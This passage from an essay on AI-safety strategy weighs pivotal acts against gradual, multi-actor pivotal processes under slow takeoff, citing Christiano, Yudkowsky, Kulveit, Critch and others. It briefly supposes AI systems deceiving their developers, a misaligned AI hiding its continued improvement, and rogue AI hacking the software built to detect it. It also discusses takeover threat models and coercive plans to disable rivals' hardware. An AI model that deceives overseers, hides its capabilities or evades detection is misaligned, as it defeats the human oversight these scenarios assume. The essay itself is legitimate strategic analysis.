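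Gradual takeoff helps because each generation of AI can use up many of these opportunities before a stronger generation arrives. A company that makes alignment research 10% faster, or fixes a thousand software flaws, also makes the world somewhat safer, even if it never does anything dramatic. Christiano thinks that looking for a single pivotal act gives people an unrealistic picture of what AI laboratories should do.

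But ordinary competition uses up only the opportunities that people are willing to take. A reader made this objection in a comment on the essay *Continuity Assumptions* (Kulveit, 2022). The reader listed defences that people would already need to have in place against an uncontrolled AI, including defences against hostile nanotechnology, plagues, attacks on the power grid and attempts to trick countries into nuclear war. Some of these may be technically harder than the attacks. Others require countries to cooperate, or to spend money on a threat that still seems hypothetical. Laws also restrict what defenders can do, and defenders may not trust their own AI enough to use it fully. An army, for example, is unlikely to give an AI access to the computers that control its nuclear weapons, even to make those computers more secure.

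The reader thought people could probably cope with one late defence, unless it was the one against nanotechnology, but not with two or three. If six of the other defences each have an independent 90% chance of being ready in time, the chance that at least two are late is 11%. If each has only an 80% chance, it rises to 34%. Christiano's argument therefore gives a good reason to expect ordinary work to provide a lot of safety, but it doesn't show that this will be enough.

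### Why Yudkowsky thinks weak acts cannot add up

In *AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022), Yudkowsky argues that if all the powerful actors hold back together, they only delay the point at which weaker actors can destroy the world, unless progress in both hardware and software stops completely worldwide. He expects five other actors to have that ability two years after the leading actor does, and weaker and weaker actors to gain it later, because chips are everywhere and algorithms keep improving.

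Yudkowsky argues that building only safe, weak AI doesn't help either. A sponge is very safe, he writes, but building one does not stop a careless competitor from destroying the world six months later. He says it would be "cool" to improve public debate by having GPT-4 post scientifically literate arguments on Twitter, but that this wouldn't stop the competitor.

His claim that there are no pivotal weak acts also assumes that people don't need AI for anything they could already do themselves, which leaves out actions they are able to take but have not agreed to. Governments could register every large data centre today if enough of them believed they had to. A fairly weak AI might persuade them by showing what it can do, which is the second kind of help on Christiano's list. Yudkowsky would say that the governments oppose the plan and are about as strong as anyone who wants to impose it, but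 persuading them takes much less power than defeating them.

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth doubted that demonstrations would work. His example was gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous to study them. Everyone knows what a plague is and no huge industry depends on this research, yet in 2022 the world had not banned it. AI is harder to understand and far more profitable. This is a good reason not to rely on demonstrations alone. The American government's order against Fable 5 in June 2026 is some evidence against his view, although withdrawing a product is much easier than ending a field of research.

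### A cliff or a steep slope

Kulveit traces much of this disagreement to a belief in sharp boundaries. He compares a cliff that is a true step, with nothing between the bottom and the top, with one that looks like a step from far away but is really a very steep slope.

People who picture takeoff as a sudden step tend to sort AI systems and actions into two categories. On this view, weak systems can neither kill everyone nor help solve alignment, while strong ones can do both. AI goes from being bad at deceiving people to deceiving them so well that nobody can notice, and actions are either weak or pivotal. If the world is like this, experience with weak systems teaches people very little about strong ones.

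A gradual takeoff would also produce systems of intermediate ability. One might be slightly better than people at some kinds of research but still bad at planning a takeover. Another might try to deceive its developers and do it badly. Kulveit imagines developers who keep testing a model for deception during training, so that they would see clumsy attempts before skilful ones and could slow down or stop. They would have more than one chance to get alignment right, and might use each aligned system to help align a slightly stronger one.

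He doesn't think continuity makes AI safe, because people could align each system almost perfectly and still end up powerless in a world they no longer understand. He also doesn't expect argument to settle the matter soon. He suspects that researchers' intuitions about continuity come from how they learned to do mathematics, and notes that Christiano and Yudkowsky came little closer to agreement after years of discussion.

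Several readers replied that continuous progress, if fast enough, is as bad as a sudden jump. One imagined a new algorithm that takes 24 hours to learn as much as a preschool child and another 24 to become superintelligent. Kulveit answered that its developers could still stop it at about human level if they had good oversight, perhaps because a smaller AI disaster had frightened them. Another reader pointed out that a misaligned AI might pretend to have stopped improving at that level. *Continuity assumptions* also appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, where a reader added that real progress always comes in steps, such as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3, so the disagreement is only about how large the steps are.

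That seems right, but an intermediate system helps only if people have time to learn from it. The reader who gave the 48-hour example actually expected the climb to superintelligence to take a year or two, but thought this would be too short to solve hard safety problems and that competition would prevent anyone from pausing.

### Which threshold comes first?

Even if AI capabilities grow gradually, they eventually reach a level at which an uncontrolled AI could kill everyone and a level at which people with an aligned AI could stop all dangerous projects. A commenter under *Continuity Assumptions* read Yudkowsky as claiming that the dangerous level comes first even in a slow takeoff.

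Smooth progress could make things worse if AI becomes able to kill everyone before it becomes able to stop all dangerous projects. Suppose it gains the first ability at a capability of 60, on an invented scale, and the second at 80. If capability rises by one point a month, the world spends 20 months with AI that could kill everyone but can't yet stop all dangerous projects. A sudden jump from 59 to 81 would skip this period. If the order is reversed, smooth progress gives people 20 months to act before the danger begins.

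Christiano thinks that AI able to double the pace of AI research could also greatly speed up alignment research, and that AI will help with alignment in small ways well before that. He adds that people can usually check research much more easily than they can produce it. But AI that helps with research may not be able to stop every dangerous project, so his view requires the research to reach all the important developers before one of them makes a fatal mistake.

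No single AI can kill everyone today, and Kulveit would rather keep it that way than wait for AI strong enough to save everyone. As AI improves, defences would have to improve too, so that the level of capability needed to kill everyone keeps rising. Christiano's original argument about power similarly relies on everyone else's tools keeping up with the leader's. Both arguments fail if defences fall behind in just a few important areas.

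### Heroic acts in complex systems

A comment under *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* makes a more general argument against planning for heroic acts. Most of a nuclear power station's safety comes from adding many layers of protection and trying to stop each failure from causing another, rather than from one big intervention. A heroic act can still sometimes prevent a disaster. The commenter says armed police could have prevented the Chernobyl disaster by storming the control room and shutting the reactor down safely.

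The commenter prefers to look for forces that push developers in a good direction, such as profit, culture or useful theory. For example, if aligned AI systems perform better, companies will have a commercial reason to work on alignment. Enough forces like this might put the world on a safer path without any event that people recognise as important at the time. The commenter doesn't claim that profit alone will be enough.

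Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied that a rule about most complex systems doesn't help people recognize when they have met an exception. He added that pivotal acts may be extremely rare, but that this is no comfort if only a pivotal act can save us. He compared such an act to a specific key for a specific lock rather than a desperate gamble.

Bensinger is right that a rare act can still be necessary, but he also needs a reason to think that nothing else would work. His reason is that AI will destroy the world by default, and that the world won't move smoothly to a good future without some major deliberate action. The commenter found this very implausible. The example of the power station can't settle this, because a power station has regulators who can shut it down and engineers who have learned from earlier accidents, while nobody has yet run a superintelligence.

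### Harm done by the intention

*"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (Critch, 2022) argues that planning a pivotal act would start to do harm years before anyone carried it out, even if the act would work. Critch imagines an institution that plans to use advanced AI to shut down every other AI project by force. The institution might hack into competitors' computers, send tiny robots to destroy their hardware, run mass media campaigns against them or threaten them.

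An institution planning a pivotal act would need staff willing to treat the rest of the world as opponents. Other organisations would stop cooperating with it. As it grew, its own people would start to distrust anyone who sounded too much like an outsider. If it ever got the power it wanted, it would be under pressure to use that power quickly, before competitors could defend themselves. Employees who left would spread news of the plan, and frightened rivals would then race harder and take more risks.

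Critch adds in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* that such people would worry their employer. A chief executive who hires AI developers because they are willing to break into other companies has to wonder whether one of them will leave with a copy of the AI and use it against the company for what that employee considers the greater good.

Critch accepts most of the reasoning behind pivotal acts. He agrees that the first safe AI won't protect anyone if unsafe projects carry on elsewhere, but he thinks the world, rather than one company, should stop them. A company that develops surprising capabilities can show them to influential outsiders, who can then help to regulate AI. He even wants humanity to develop ways to destroy AI hardware in an emergency, such as non-nuclear devices that disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, but he doesn't want AI developers to do the planning.

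Wentworth replied that Critch had listed the downsides of aiming for a unilateral act without asking whether it would still lower the risk of extinction more than aiming for a joint one. Wentworth thought the unilateral act was several orders of magnitude more likely to succeed, even allowing for how other people would react to the plan. Critch thought this kind of reasoning still left out all the effects that intending such an act would have before anyone carried it out.

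Gradual takeoff directly affects Wentworth's estimate, because a company with nearly equal rivals has little chance of stopping them all. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there is a 10% chance that only a unilateral act can save humanity, and a company that prepares for one has a 1% chance of success if it is needed. Its preparations then save humanity in one case out of a thousand. If they also make rivals reckless enough to add 0.2 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe in the other 90% of cases, they cause a catastrophe almost twice as often as they prevent one. If the company's chance of success is instead 30%, as it might be after a sudden leap, the preparations are clearly worth it.

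People also disagree about the 10%. In the discussion under *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Bensinger said that a large majority of humanity's hope lay in somebody carrying out a pivotal act. Another participant put the chance that a planned pivotal act would be the solution at 2% to 5%, which is about the chance Bensinger gave to pivotal processes.

Bensinger welcomed the idea of pivotal processes, but his main complaint was about treating pivotal acts as too villainous to discuss. He pointed out that "safer" can mean "less likely to cause a bad outcome" or "less likely to be followed by a bad outcome". Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, American regulators blocked some tests for the virus. This reduced the harm that faulty tests could do, but the lack of testing did much more harm. Likewise, a careful project that renounces pivotal acts may become less dangerous itself while leaving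 the world in more danger from others. If such an act turned out to be necessary, a group that had never been able to discuss it would have to improvise.

Much of what Critch and Bensinger want is compatible. Researchers can publish work on what a pivotal act would require without any AI company hiring people to carry it out. One reader of Critch's essay similarly argued that nobody should found a company to perform a pivotal act, but that a group that finds itself able to perform one should do it. However, AI companies also read the research, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company is studying a pivotal act or preparing one.

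### How much coercion would a process need?

Critch's example of a pivotal process is an "AI immune system", in which the internet becomes much more secure and a network of electromagnetic devices physically shuts down any equipment that seems to be running rogue AI. If many groups built it, the world would change one piece at a time, and nobody would have reason to fear that a single laboratory was about to take over.

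Yudkowsky replied that Critch's proposal sounded gentle only because it was vague. He asked who would control the devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would use against countries that refused. For example, he asked whether drones would kill political leaders who opposed the plan. He thought nobody could judge whether the proposal was less frightening than burning all GPUs until Critch described it in more detail.

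Another reader thought that a device for disabling a distant data centre would in practice be much like a missile, and asked what would happen if the suspected rogue AI were in China or Russia. The system would also make mistakes, and each false alarm would set off an attack. Yet another reader argued that software able to recognise rogue AI would probably be so complicated that a rogue AI could hack it.

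So spreading an action over many actors changes who consents to it and who can correct it, but doesn't remove the coercion. Most people accept tax collectors and weapons inspectors their governments have agreed to, but would resist a private company that did the same work with its own robots. Critch claims only that a process is a safer and more practical goal than a single company's act, not that it will succeed.

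### Ten years without a dangerous model

The two approaches are easier to compare if they have the same goal, such as a ten-year delay before any project trains a dangerous model. This delay would count as a pivotal act in the original sense only if people used it to make the world permanently safer. *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* criticizes the use of the term for delays of a few years or decades. But nearly every plan for stopping dangerous AI includes a delay.

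Suppose one company attempts a pivotal act, and its AI disables all the world's advanced chips in a day. Every government now considers the company an enemy. The company has to defend itself against their armies, or they will arrest its staff and start making chips again. It also has to watch the chip factories for ten years and decide which hospitals and banks may have new computers. One commenter on Critch's first essay concluded that the company would more or less have to become a world government. An AI that could do all this safely might not be much easier to build than a fully aligned one, even though a pivotal act is supposed to require less than full alignment.

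A gentler version would rely on fast software copies of researchers, as in Yudkowsky's non-destructive example. Bensinger has suggested that thousands of these copies could monitor AI projects everywhere and intervene precisely when one became dangerous. This avoids mass destruction, but the company still has to police everyone else for ten years, and in a gradual takeoff that would include armies and rivals whose AI is nearly as good as its own.

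Many states could work towards the same goal in stages. They might begin by registering chips and large data centres, then admit inspectors and pass laws that allow a quick halt. Later they could limit the size of training runs, and finally ban the dangerous ones. They could correct mistakes at each stage before going further. But the inspections might leak commercial secrets, everyone would lose the benefits of the banned AI, and some governments might abuse their new powers. The participating states would eventually have to decide what to do about a country that refused to join. They could cut off its supply of chips, impose sanctions, or sabotage or bomb its data centres, so they would still face Yudkowsky's questions about violence.

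A simple calculation shows how much the early stages would achieve. Suppose that, with today's algorithms, a dangerous model requires two years of computing on all the world's chips. Suppose also that the number of chips stays fixed and one secret project gets every chip the agreement doesn't cover. The table shows how long this project would take at different rates of algorithmic improvement.

| Share of chips covered | No improvement | 1.3 times as efficient each year | 3 times as efficient each year |
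| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2 years | 1.6 years | 1.1 years |
| 50% | 4 years | 2.7 years | 1.5 years |
| 80% | 10 years | 4.9 years | 2.3 years |
| 96% | 50 years | 10 years | 3.7 years |

In this table, every additional chip under control adds some delay, with no sharp threshold, as Kulveit's picture would suggest. Covering 80% of chips is enough for a ten-year delay if algorithms stop improving. But if algorithms become three times as efficient each year, which is close to one of the recent estimates for the main training run, even 96% coverage gives a delay of less than four years. Algorithms would probably improve more slowly under an agreement, because researchers would have fewer chips for experiments, but the states would still have to restrain research as well as hardware, as Yudkowsky said.

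The same figures apply to a company that destroys 96% of the world's chips and keeps anyone from replacing them. It would gain less than four years if research continued at that pace, so it would have to control researchers too. Neither version is a single act, because both need an institution that lasts ten years. States already have such institutions, but the company would have to create one while at war with everyone else.

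Seth Herd, another AI safety researcher, argues that if takeoff is slow, a pivotal act is likely to be risky or bloody because other actors are strong enough to resist, but if nobody performs one, dangerous AI spreads to more and more owners. A staged agreement avoids this dilemma only if the countries with most of the chips join before dangerous AI has spread too far. They then need little force against the few that stay out. If the United States or China refuses to join, the other has to accept the spread of dangerous AI or risk a war to stop it.

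### Infeasible, unnecessary or unwise

Someone can believe that a pivotal act is infeasible and also that nothing else will save us. Herd's dilemma comes close to this position. The claims that a pivotal act is infeasible, unnecessary and a bad goal therefore need separate arguments, and continuity supports some of them more strongly than others.

Gradual takeoff mainly supports the claim that a pivotal act is infeasible, at least for a company. When weaker AI spreads before stronger AI arrives, a company that wants to stop everyone else faces rivals and governments with tools nearly as good as its own. The argument could fail if progress accelerated inside one company and widened its lead very quickly. It is also weaker for states, since a government that controls most of the world's chips could switch them off without first leaping ahead in AI.

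Gradual progress only weakly supports the claim that a pivotal act is unnecessary. It makes intermediate systems likely, and people could use these to study alignment, demonstrate danger and strengthen defences. But a pivotal act is unnecessary only if people do this work in time and AI becomes useful enough before it becomes too dangerous, and gradual progress doesn't guarantee either.

The claim that a pivotal act is a bad thing to aim for hardly depends on takeoff being gradual. A company that planned to disable its competitors would frighten them even if everyone expected a sudden leap. Gradual takeoff makes the plan worse mainly because it lowers the chance of success and gives other people years to discover the plan and respond. Someone who expected a sudden leap might accept the same harm for a much better chance of success.

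A pivotal act is therefore the wrong thing for an AI company to plan for in a gradual takeoff. The case against planning is much weaker for governments, which can openly prepare to shut down data centres in an emergency, as Critch recommends, and agree with each other beforehand on when to do it.
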